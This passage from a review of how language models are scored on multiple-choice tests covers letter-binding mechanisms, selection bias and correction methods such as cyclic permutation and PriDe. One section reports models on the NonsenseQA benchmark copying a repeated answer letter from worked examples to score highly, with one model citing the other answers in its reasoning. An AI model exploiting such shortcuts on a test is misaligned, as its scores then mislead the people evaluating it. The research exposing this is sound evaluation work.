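| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT are one point apart when scored by option text and 36 points apart when scored by letter. This suggests that instruction training mostly taught the model to use the letter format, although that format also lets a model compare the options by showing them together. The letter scores alone could give the impression that the training had taught the model a great deal of science.

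Once a model can match options to their letters, scoring by letter has the practical advantage of being less sensitive to capitalisation. When Robinson and colleagues randomly changed the capitalisation of the options, Codex lost 12.4 points on average when scored by option text but only 1.3 when scored by letter.

Researchers still use the agreement measure to decide which models they can test by letter. *CodeReviewQA* (2025), a test of how well models understand comments on code, requires agreement significantly above one divided by the number of options. This excludes a model that always picks the same letter, but not one that picks at random. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) uses the measure to link weak binding to selection bias, which the next section covers.

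### Three ways to look inside a model

Agreement shows whether a model's letter follows its chosen option, but not how the model gets from the option to the letter. To study that process, researchers read or alter the model's hidden states.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Researchers record the hidden state at one layer and position for many questions, then fit weighted sums of its numbers to predict the correct option. If the probe also works on new questions, the hidden state contains that information in an easily readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe might also detect that a question is about biology, even if the choice of letter never depends on that. The information could also be a by-product of a choice computed elsewhere in the model.

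The logit lens from the previous section, also called *vocabulary projection*, reads a hidden state as token probabilities. It needs no training and shows the layer at which a letter becomes readable as a prediction, but it can miss information that isn't yet in that form.

*Activation patching* tests for cause and effect. Researchers run the planet question twice, once with Mercury at B and once with Mercury at D, and save a hidden state from the second run. Then they rerun the first prompt, swapping in the saved state at the same layer and position. If the output changes from B to D, the state carried information that determines the letter, but patching alone doesn't identify what that information is. If the output doesn't change, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant, because later parts of the network may compensate.

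### First the option, then its letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. Each of its 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which can each draw information from different earlier positions. Using six MMLU subjects in which Chinchilla did particularly well, the researchers looked for the components that directly raised the logit of the correct letter. They found that 32 of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the total increase. When they replaced the outputs of these 45 components with those from a prompt with a different answer, the model mostly gave the correct letter for the other prompt.

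The most interesting of them are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the label of the correct option and copy that letter towards the output. The label's own hidden state can't show that its option is right, because the label comes before the option's text and information moves only to later positions. The correct letter heads therefore need other information to find the label. Lieberum and colleagues found that it likely comes from "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the text of the correct option and pass information to the final position.

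That information seems to be partly the option's place in the list, such as "second item". To test this, the researchers reduced the information the heads match on to three dimensions and changed the labels. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, this simplified version accounted for only part of the heads' effect. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore match on information that is partly general and partly specific to the familiar A, B, C and D.

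Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found a similar process in three smaller and newer models. They patched the hidden state at the final position from one prompt into another, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the state at layer 24 was the first that decisively switched the output to the other prompt's letter, and a single attention head was responsible. The logit lens showed the largest rises in the letter's probability later, at layers 26 and 29. So for a few layers the hidden state already determined the letter, but the logit lens did not yet show it clearly. The important layers were largely the same for HellaSwag, MMLU and an easy copying task, so the model seems to find the letter in the same way whatever the subject.

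The researchers then replaced the labels with Q, Z, R and X. In earlier layers, Olmo and Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt. They switched abruptly to the prompt's labels at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. With the labels 1 to 4, the models did not give noticeable probability to A, B, C and D first. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that Olmo's layer 24 may encode the position of the chosen option and layer 29 the label at that position. The late switch could also explain why some models have trouble with unusual labels.

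### Separating the option from its label

These two studies mostly examined the final position, just before the answer. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the decision earlier in the prompt. They trained probes to identify the winning option at several positions, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. At the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer", the probes could already identify it in the middle layers. At the closing tokens "Answer: (", they could do so only in later layers.

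In an ordinary prompt, the second option always has the label B. A probe that identifies Mercury as the winner might therefore be reading "second option" or "letter B" from the hidden state. To tell these apart, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, left the option texts where they were, and applied the same probes without retraining them. The planet question could then look like this:

| Place in the list | Ordinary prompt | Shuffled labels |
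|---|---|---|
| First | A. Venus | C. Venus |
| Second | B. Mercury | D. Mercury |
| Third | C. Mars | A. Mars |
| Fourth | D. Jupiter | B. Jupiter |

The correct letter is now D, but Mercury is still the second option. A probe trained on ordinary prompts has one category for "second option, letter B" and another for "fourth option, letter D". The probe will pick the B category if the hidden state contains the winning option's position, and the D category if it contains the letter the model is about to output.

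At the line break after the last option, the probes matched the chosen option's position in the list in the middle layers, but did not match its label at any layer. Close to the answer, in the late layers, they matched the label but no longer the position. The models therefore seem to select an option as soon as they have processed the list, and to retrieve its label only just before answering.

Patching complicates this account. Wong and colleagues patched the part of the hidden state that the winner probe reads. This had a negligible effect on the output at the line break after the last option, and a large effect only at the opening bracket, the last token before the answer. A probe can decode the winner at the line break, but the model doesn't seem to use that information to choose its letter, at least not in the form the probe reads.

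A second probe gave the opposite result. It read the line break after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. The researchers changed only the component that this probe reads, to move the mark of a correct option to a different one. This recovered 75% to 87% of the logit difference between the two versions of the prompt in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen, so the models do use this signal when they choose a letter.

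Wong and colleagues also patched this component with the options matched by content instead of by label, and the output did not move towards the other prompt's letter. They take the contrast as a sign that the signal is tied to the label. But matching by content gives the correct option the mark it already has, so one would expect little change whatever the signal is tied to.

The evidence for this order of events comes from two fairly small models, one prompt template and easy questions. Wong and colleagues warn that models may work differently at other sizes or when a prompt asks for an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only questions that a model got right in both versions, so their results are better evidence of how binding succeeds than of how it fails. All three methods also need access to hidden states, which commercial APIs normally don't provide.

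### Telling ignorance from failed binding

A simpler control uses only the model's answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options yellow, grey, blue and pink. Every model they tested scored 100% when it could answer with the colour instead of a letter. If one of these models gets the lettered version wrong, the format must be the cause.

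Wiegreffe and colleagues put the correct colour in each of the four places and used three sets of labels (A to D, Q/Z/R/X and 1 to 4), which makes 12 prompts per question. Each model's score was its accuracy with its worst set of labels, averaged over the four places. A model that always gives the same letter gets 25%. Many models scored at or near 100% on the colours but far lower on HellaSwag and MMLU. They conclude that the errors on those two tests come from the difficulty of the questions and not from binding options to letters.

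Wong and colleagues changed the wording to "This object is white", because a model may have learned the colour of corn or bananas in training and could answer without using the prompt.

The colour questions can also show when a model learns the format. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved copies of Olmo 7B from different points in its training. Its accuracy rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, though some of these copies still did badly on the harder tests. Gu and colleagues saw a similar delay in the MMLU letter scores of a related OLMo model.

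Olmo 7B learned to rank the right letter highest before it learned to give that letter most of the probability. At 100,000 and 200,000 training steps, the right letter usually ranked highest, but its lead was small and grew only with much more training. During this period, small changes to the network could still change the top letter.

Larger models can also pass where smaller ones from the same family fail. Lieberum and colleagues scored three sizes of Chinchilla on MMLU with five solved examples:

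| Parameters | Letter scoring | Option-text scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some answers that its letter choices didn't reflect. On an artificial task that required only finding the label next to a given token, the two smaller models did no better than chance. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that this is because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard for a network to learn. The newer Qwen 2.5 handles the lettered format with only 1.5 billion parameters, which supports this explanation.

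Scoring by letter instead of by option text can substantially change how models compare. In published scores collected by Gu and colleagues, Llama2-13B and the newer Llama3-8B have almost the same option-text score on ARC-Challenge (59.4% and 60.2%), but by letter they score 67.6% and 78.6%. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo family, used only letters for MMLU because all the relevant models scored much higher that way.

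A model that passes the colour test can still do badly with letters on other tasks. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two procedures on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without solved examples. The models averaged 63.6% on MMLU by letter and 40.1% by option text. On HellaSwag they averaged 34.4% by letter and 70.8% by option text. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, they averaged 60.3% by letter and 78.0% by option text.

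Lee and colleagues argue that weak binding can't fully explain these gaps, because even models that bind well do worse on some tasks when they answer by letter. They suspect that HellaSwag suits option-text scoring because it asks how a passage continues, which is what language models are trained to predict. Solved examples narrowed the gap, but even ten often didn't close it. A low letter score on HellaSwag is therefore weak evidence that the questions are too hard for a model, even if the model gets every colour question right.

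### When an attention head beats the letter

If a model settles on an option before it looks up the letter, researchers should sometimes be able to read the right option from the network even when the letter is wrong. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, do this with single attention heads. A head computes where to attend by comparing a list of numbers from the current position, called the query, with a list from each earlier position, called the key. For each option, the researchers multiply the head's query at the end of the prompt, number by number, by its key at the line break after that option, and add up the products. They take the option with the highest total as the head's choice.

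They call the useful heads select-and-copy heads and found them mostly in the middle layers. These are some of their results without solved examples:

| Model and test | Most probable letter | Best single head |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, HaluDialogue (spotting false statements in dialogues) | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, HellaSwag | 82.5% | 82.1% |
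| LLaMA-3-70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |

The advantage is large in some cases and absent in others. When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the output of all these heads to zero in LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to near chance, so the model relies on them. They conclude that later layers sometimes override a correct choice. A correction for selection bias removed part of the gap on some models and datasets.

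These percentages overstate what the model could have done by itself. The researchers used 5% of the questions, with their correct answers, to pick the best of LLaMA-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They measured accuracy on the remaining questions, so the head's score is a fair estimate, but they made no comparable use of correct answers to improve the model's choice of letter. They also added two options that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know". A model that often chose them would score lower when judged by its letter, while the selection would favour heads that rarely chose them.

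Some heads work well across datasets. Four heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B were more accurate than the model's letter answers on all four tests. Heads selected on an artificial word-matching task, which needs no factual knowledge, also did well on MMLU and a reading test, though less well on HellaSwag and the dialogues.

*Think, Align, Select* (Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues) applied the method to newer models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought.

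| Model | Direct answer: letter | Direct answer: best head | After a chain of thought: letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 28.8% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.2% | 44.4% | 37.7% |

Judged only by the letters it outputs, Qwen3-14B seems to gain almost 29 points from written reasoning. But one of its heads scored just as high before the model had written anything, so some of the gain may come from a better link between the chosen option and the letter rather than from better reasoning about the question. Qwen3 models normally reason in writing first, so an instruction to output only a letter may also be unfamiliar to them. The similar scores are not conclusive, because the head and the chain of thought may have got different questions right, and Obozov and colleagues again used correct answers to choose the head.

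## How much do the order and labels of the options change the score?

Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose certain options because of their label or position, regardless of their content. For example, a model that can identify Mercury as the planet with the shortest year, and can match options to letters, can still answer A when Mercury is option C. This bias raises the score when the correct answers happen to have the favoured label or position, and lowers it when they don't.

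*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured selection bias in 20 models. In one test, the researchers moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, then to C, then to D, and scored the models on each version without giving them solved examples.

| Model | Original order | All correct answers at A | At B | At C | At D |
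|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

LLaMA-30B's score on the same questions and option texts varies by 27 points depending on which letter is correct. When the correct answer is always at A, it scores higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leads it by 14 points in the original order. The favoured letter differs between models, even between models of different sizes trained on the same data. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models learn which letter is most often correct in their training text.

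These results are three years old, but other researchers soon confirmed them on newer models. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the test on 11 models. Llama-2-7B scored 66.4% when every correct answer was at A and 23.4%, below chance, when every correct answer was at D. Yi-34B, the most accurate of the 11, still scored between 66.2% and 78.1% depending on the position.

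Shuffling the options can change how models rank, even without the extreme step of moving every correct answer to the same letter. Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects, after rewriting options such as "all of the above" whose meaning depends on their position. Five of the 11 models changed rank, and Yi-6B fell from third place to ninth.

### Measuring the bias by recall

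Zheng and colleagues measure selection bias as the standard deviation of a model's recalls for the different letters. The recall of C is the share of questions with the correct answer C that the model gets right. A standard deviation of zero means that the model does equally well whichever letter is correct. They use recall instead of counting how often the model chooses each letter because those counts also depend on how often each letter is correct. If C is the correct answer to 40% of the questions, a perfect model chooses C 40% of the time and looks biased by that count, but its recall is 100% for every letter.

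If we treat LLaMA-30B's four scores in the table as recalls, their standard deviation is 9.7 points. Zheng and colleagues measured 8.5 points with the options in their original order, where each recall comes from a different set of questions. Using this standard deviation to measure bias requires assuming that the correct answers are placed at random. If questions whose answer is D were harder than the rest, the recall of D would be low even for an unbiased model.

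### Is it the letter or the place?

In an ordinary test, A is always first and D always last, so a model that often chooses A may favour the letter itself (label bias) or whichever option comes first (position bias). Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these biases with two experiments.

First, they shuffled the labels and left the options in place, as Wong and colleagues later did for their probes. Each letter could appear in any position, so a preference for one position should no longer favour any letter. The standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recalls on MMLU hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they then removed the labels and had the model write out its chosen option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. They concluded that label bias is the main cause and that position bias is weaker and less regular.

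The second experiment changes the scoring method as well as the list. Without labels, a model can't answer with a letter, so Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the length-normalised probability of each option's text. Alzahrani and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the letters in the list but scores the option texts, and it too reduced selection bias compared with letter scoring. So the bias seems to depend at least partly on having to answer with a label.

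Removing the labels did not help every model. The standard deviation rose from 7.5 to 9.6 points for Llama-2-13B on MMLU and fell only from 8.5 to 7.0 for LLaMA-30B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that label bias and position bias may partly cancel each other in some models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports a related effect when models write multiple-choice questions. They put the correct answer first more often without labels.

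Alzahrani and colleagues dispute that the shuffling experiment is conclusive. When they shuffled the options together with their labels, selection bias rose in some models and fell in others, by widely varying amounts. They also replaced the letters with symbols that have no natural order, such as $, & and #, or with rare characters. Most models became more biased, whereas the bias should have shrunk if it came only from a preference for familiar letters. All the models became less accurate. Shuffling the rare symbols changed the bias unpredictably. They could not determine how much of the bias comes from labels and how much from position.

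The dispute matters less for correcting a score than for explaining the bias. If a test always puts A first, a tester can estimate the combined preference for the letter A and the first position, and remove it without knowing how much comes from each.

Removing the labels altogether lowered accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA across the 20 models when the prompt had no solved examples. With five solved examples, it raised average accuracy by 1.2 and 4.0 points. But without labels, the model can't answer with a single letter, so this approach can't fix a single-token evaluation.

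### Averaging over rotated orders

Cyclic permutation keeps the letters and runs the same question several times. The labels stay in place while the options rotate, so that with *n* options, *n* runs put every option under every letter exactly once. The tester then averages each option's probability over the runs:

averaged probability of an option = sum of the probabilities of its letters in the n rotations / n

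Suppose a model answering the planet question leans towards the letter A and only slightly favours Mercury. The invented numbers below show how it divides probability among the four letters.

| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Venus 38.0% | Mercury 35.0% | Mars 15.0% | Jupiter 12.0% |
| Rotated once | Jupiter 33.7% | Venus 25.0% | Mercury 29.5% | Mars 11.8% |
| Rotated twice | Mars 33.3% | Jupiter 22.2% | Venus 21.1% | Mercury 23.3% |
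| Rotated three times | Mercury 53.3% | Mars 17.9% | Jupiter 15.2% | Venus 13.6% |

The model answers A every time, so it picks four different planets. After averaging, Mercury leads with 35.3%, ahead of Venus with 24.4%. Each planet was under A once, so the preference for A helped all of them about equally.

Cyclic permutation combines a model's predictions over four rotations of the options instead of all 24 possible orders, which saves most of the computing time. On MMLU without solved examples, it lowered the standard deviation of recalls by 8.7 points and raised accuracy by 4.9 points, averaged over Zheng and colleagues' 20 models. LLaMA-13B's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 47.7%. These scores combine four forward passes, so they overstate what the model gets right in one.

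### Estimating the preference for each letter

PriDe, Zheng and colleagues' own method, needs the rotations for only a small part of the test. It treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of two things: a prior, which is the model's preference for that letter on any question, and a belief about the option that the letter stands for. For letter *i* in rotation *r*,

observed(i, r) = prior(i) × belief(option at i in r) / Z(r)

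where Z(r) is the number that makes the probabilities in that rotation add up to one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log observed(i, r) = log prior(i) + log belief(option at i in r) − log Z(r)

The next step is to average this over all *n* rotations. Every option appears under letter *i* once, so the average of the belief term is the same for A, B, C and D. The average of log Z(r) doesn't depend on the letter either. What remains is

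average of log observed(i, r) = log prior(i) + a constant

Applying softmax to the four averages removes the constant and gives the prior. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers.

In the planet table, averaging the logarithms in each column and converting back gives 38.8%, 24.3%, 19.4% and 14.6%. Scaled to add up to one, these become a prior of (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15). To correct the original order, the tester divides each observed probability by the prior for its letter:

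| Letter and option | Observed | Prior | Observed / prior | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Venus | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 24.4% |
| B. Mercury | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 35.9% |
| C. Mars | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 19.2% |
| D. Jupiter | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 20.5% |

The choice changes from A to B. A had the highest probability, but it was lower than this model usually gives A, while B's was considerably higher than usual.

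Zheng and colleagues ran all the rotations on only a sample of the questions, often 5%, and averaged the priors they found. They divided the probabilities on the remaining questions by this average, so each of those questions needed only one forward pass. With four options, the whole procedure takes 1.15 times as many passes as an uncorrected test, while full cyclic permutation takes four times as many.

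PriDe takes less compute than cyclic permutation but also corrects less. On ARC-Challenge, PriDe with a 5% sample lowered the standard deviation of recalls by 5.6 points on average and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Cyclic permutation lowered the standard deviation by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7. PriDe can also add bias to a model that had little. It raised Llama-2-70B's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge from 2.3 to 5.2 points.

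PriDe needs the probabilities of all the letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo's API didn't provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers to each prompt, which removes much of the saving.

### Is the preference really independent of the options?

PriDe makes two assumptions that can fail separately. The first is that, on any one question, the model's bias toward the letter A doesn't depend on which option is labeled A, and its underlying confidence in Mercury doesn't depend on where Mercury appears. The second is that a single average prior over the letters fits all the questions.

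A tester can check the first assumption on any question that has all four rotations. Each rotation gives three independent probabilities, since the fourth follows from the other three, so there are twelve measurements. The formula has six free values, three for the prior and three for the beliefs. The tester can use the six extra measurements to check whether the formula holds in real data. Dividing each row of the planet table by the prior should give the same four beliefs, with Mercury first every time. The invented numbers pass because they follow the formula exactly. If a real model still favoured different planets in different rows after division by that question's own prior, the formula would be wrong for that question.

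Ok, Park and Lee (2026) provide evidence on both assumptions together in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*. They scored 41 open models by letter on 12 benchmarks, using every rotation of each question's options. They then measured what they call the flip rate, the share of questions on which a model's chosen option changed with the order. If both assumptions held and the estimated prior were accurate, PriDe would reduce the flip rate to zero, apart from ties.

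The PriDe correction barely changed the share of questions whose answers flipped. On benchmarks with at least three options, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but another 2.7% started. PriDe did reduce how strongly the changing answers favoured particular letters. When Ok and colleagues assigned the same prior to the wrong letters as a control, the answers favoured particular letters more strongly, so the prior does capture a real preference.

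The remaining flips mean that at least one condition for a perfect correction fails, but the experiment can't show which. Ok and colleagues used one average prior for each model and benchmark, so the flips could come from errors in estimating that prior, from preferences that vary between questions, or from beliefs that change with the order of the options. The check with a separate prior for each question would narrow down the cause.

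### Patterns in the solved examples

Solved examples in the prompt can introduce their own bias. With five examples and four letters, some letters must be correct more often than others. LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely with no examples and too often with five.

Alzahrani and colleagues moved the correct answers of all five examples to the same letter. Averaged over three subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 22.0% when every example answer was A and 34.3% when every one was D. They also report much larger losses compared with a five-example baseline. Phi-2, for example, fell from 56.8% to between 36.7% and 41.7%. Those losses are hard to interpret because the baseline seems to cover all of MMLU and the lower scores only the three subjects. In another experiment, phi-2 scored only about 38% on three hard subjects without any examples.

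Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, built NonsenseQA, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Each question is five to twenty random words, and each of its four options is one to six random words. For each question, they picked the "correct" option at random. A model can't know or work out that answer, so without other clues it should score about 25%.

Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using prompts with five solved examples. Under the usual letter format, some models reached a median accuracy above 95% by using the example answers. When the researchers moved the correct answer of the test question to C, they also moved the correct answers of the five examples to C, so a model could get every question right by copying the repeated letter. With the examples in their original order, the same strategy would do no better than chance.

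The models used the pattern to different degrees. GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, referred to the other questions' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B didn't mention them but still consistently scored above 50%. Gemma-3-27B scored high only in some runs, and its median score was about 50%.

All of these models generated text, often reasoning before they answered, so NonsenseQA is evidence about lettered tests in general, not just single-token scoring. It doesn't show how well a model could find the pattern in one forward pass. But written reasoning doesn't always protect a test from shortcuts, because it can also help a model notice and use one.

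To remedy this, Nowak and colleagues replaced every label with a dash and asked the model to write out its answer. A small embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, matched the response to the closest option. Median accuracy on NonsenseQA fell by 12.5 to 52 points, depending on the model. Several models came close to 25%, but others remained near 50%, perhaps because the correct answers in the examples were still in the same place.

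On five real benchmarks, the dash format reduced the variance of accuracy across answer positions to about a third on average, but the benefit varied greatly. MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, showed almost no average reduction. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers moved only the test answers and left the examples unchanged. Variance fell to about half, and nine of the 13 models improved. Part of the larger reductions elsewhere may therefore come from breaking the pattern in the examples, which a tester can also do by varying the example answers.

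### Newer models and written reasoning

Studies from 2025 still found selection bias in commercial models, though not always towards the same letter. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT models, Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoided D. In that test, a model's average score over all four answer positions was very close to its score in a single run, because the correct answers in the original test were spread almost evenly over the letters.

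Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU to repeat the answer-moving test on newer models, with and without a chain of thought. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores at its best and worst answer positions. The models' built-in reasoning mode was switched off.

| Model | No examples, direct | No examples, CoT | Five examples, direct | Five examples, CoT |
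|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

The results only partly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are less biased. The smallest model is more biased than the rest, but bias in the direct answers doesn't fall steadily with size. Without examples, Qwen3-235B has a wider gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, has a wider gap than the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. A tester can't assume that a large recent model is safe to score by letter in a single order.

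A chain of thought usually narrowed the gap. Without examples, the average gap across the study's eight models fell from 8.0 to 3.5 points. But GPT-5.2 didn't improve, and with five examples its gap grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points. The results were also less stable in other languages. With a chain of thought and no examples, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 points for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

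Zheng and colleagues found much less benefit in 2023. When GPT-3.5 Turbo reasoned in writing first, the standard deviation of its recalls fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Telling it that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them without bias didn't help either. Newer models may make better use of written reasoning, but a comparison with one older model can't show why.

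Models that produce long reasoning by default seem to be the least affected by position. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 was more even across positions with its reasoning mode on than with it off. DeepSeek-V4 was already nearly even with an ordinary chain of thought, and its accuracy was lower in reasoning mode. Li and colleagues describe such models as almost immune to position bias, but their evidence comes from only two DeepSeek models.

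A commercial model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the order of the options. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models to answer 535 MMLU questions with a single letter. They presented the options in all four rotations, using the original order twice.

| Model | Answer changed between two runs in the same order | Answer changed between two different orders | Answer changed at least once across the four rotations |
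|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 34.2% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answer clearly more often when the options were reordered than when the same prompt was repeated. Without the repeated run, a tester might have attributed all of the 34.2% to option order. GPT-6.1 Sol's low figures don't count as single-token results because testers can't switch off its reasoning.

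### What a balanced average hides

Spreading the correct answers evenly over the letters, or averaging accuracy over all the rotations, prevents a favoured letter from raising or lowering the overall score, but it doesn't make individual answers more stable. For example, one model might answer half the questions correctly in every order and the rest wrongly in every order, while another answers every question correctly in two of the four orders. Both would average 50% over the four rotations, even though the order affects only the second model's answers.

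A model can get a perfect result on a bias measure even when its choices depend on the order of the options. For example, a model might always answer A to the first question of a four-question test, B to the second, C to the third and D to the fourth, whatever the order of the options. The option it chooses then changes with every rotation of every question. But over the four rotations it uses every letter equally often and has a recall of 25% for each, so the standard deviation of its recalls is zero.

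Ok and colleagues give a formula for how this happens. They measure how unevenly a model's answers are spread over the letters by the standard deviation of the letters' shares. When every option appears equally often at every place, this equals

flip rate × standard deviation of the letters' shares among the flipping questions

If a model picks the same answer to a question as the options rotate through every position, it picks each letter once, so that question can't make the letter shares uneven. Questions where its answer changes can, but only if the changes favor the same letters overall. A low value for unevenness can therefore mean that few answers change, or that many change but favor different letters and cancel out.

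One of the flipping questions in their data asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations. It was right only in the original order, where heat was at A, so testing that order alone would have made it look as if the model knew the answer.

Flips occur mostly on questions where the model's top two options have similar probabilities, and more accurate models flip much less. The link with accuracy is partly arithmetic, because a model that flips on a question must get it wrong in at least one rotation. With four options and an average accuracy of 90%, at most 40% of questions can flip. But accuracy and flipping were also closely linked where this limit had no effect.

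Cyclic permutation averages the probabilities instead of the scores, which gives a single combined answer. In the planet example, the model's average score over the four rotations is 25%, while the averaged probabilities pick Mercury and earn the full point. The combined answer doesn't change with the rotation, but only because it already includes every rotation. It can also be wrong, since the result would have been just as stable if the averages had favoured Venus.

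Ok and colleagues tested a shorter version of this approach, which multiplies an option's probabilities in an order and in its reverse. An option that was at A is then at D, so a preference that declines from A to D largely cancels. With the prior from the planet example, A and D together give 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.060, and B and C give 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.050. A preference for both A and D over B and C would survive. The researchers compared this method with PriDe on tests with at least three options:

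| Method | Accuracy gap between best and worst answer position | Model pairs whose ranking changes with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
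| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and the reversal method narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but only the reversal method makes rankings more stable. It also adds more consistently wrong answers than correct ones. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the flip rate and the lean of the flipping answers alongside accuracy. Testers can calculate both from the same rotations without knowing the correct answers, so they can also use them for questions about opinions or preferences.

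## Is the most probable letter the answer the model would write?

Averaging over rotated options can correct a preference for A, but the corrected letter may still differ from the answer a user would get. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of four tokens at the start of the response. A chatbot that can keep writing may open with "Sure", refuse to answer, or name an option other than the most probable letter. The option it chooses in its full response is its text answer.

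### Comparing the letter with the full response

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer in six models trained to follow instructions (three Llama 2 chat models from Meta and three models from Mistral). They used MMLU and 414 survey questions on public issues, and showed each question with its options in ten different orders. They also compared four versions of the instruction, two of them from an earlier study. The first asked the model to select an option, the second to give only a single letter, and the third to start with a single letter. The fourth showed the format with a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C".

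Reading the text answers took some work. A search for a capital letter followed by a full stop identified the right option in only 55% of the survey responses. Wang and colleagues therefore labelled 2,070 responses by hand and trained a language model to classify them, which reached 99% accuracy on responses held back from training. For MMLU, they used a similar classifier from a companion study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which also tested Google's Gemma-7b. These are the MMLU results when the instruction asked for only a single letter:

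| Model | Letter and text answer differ | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
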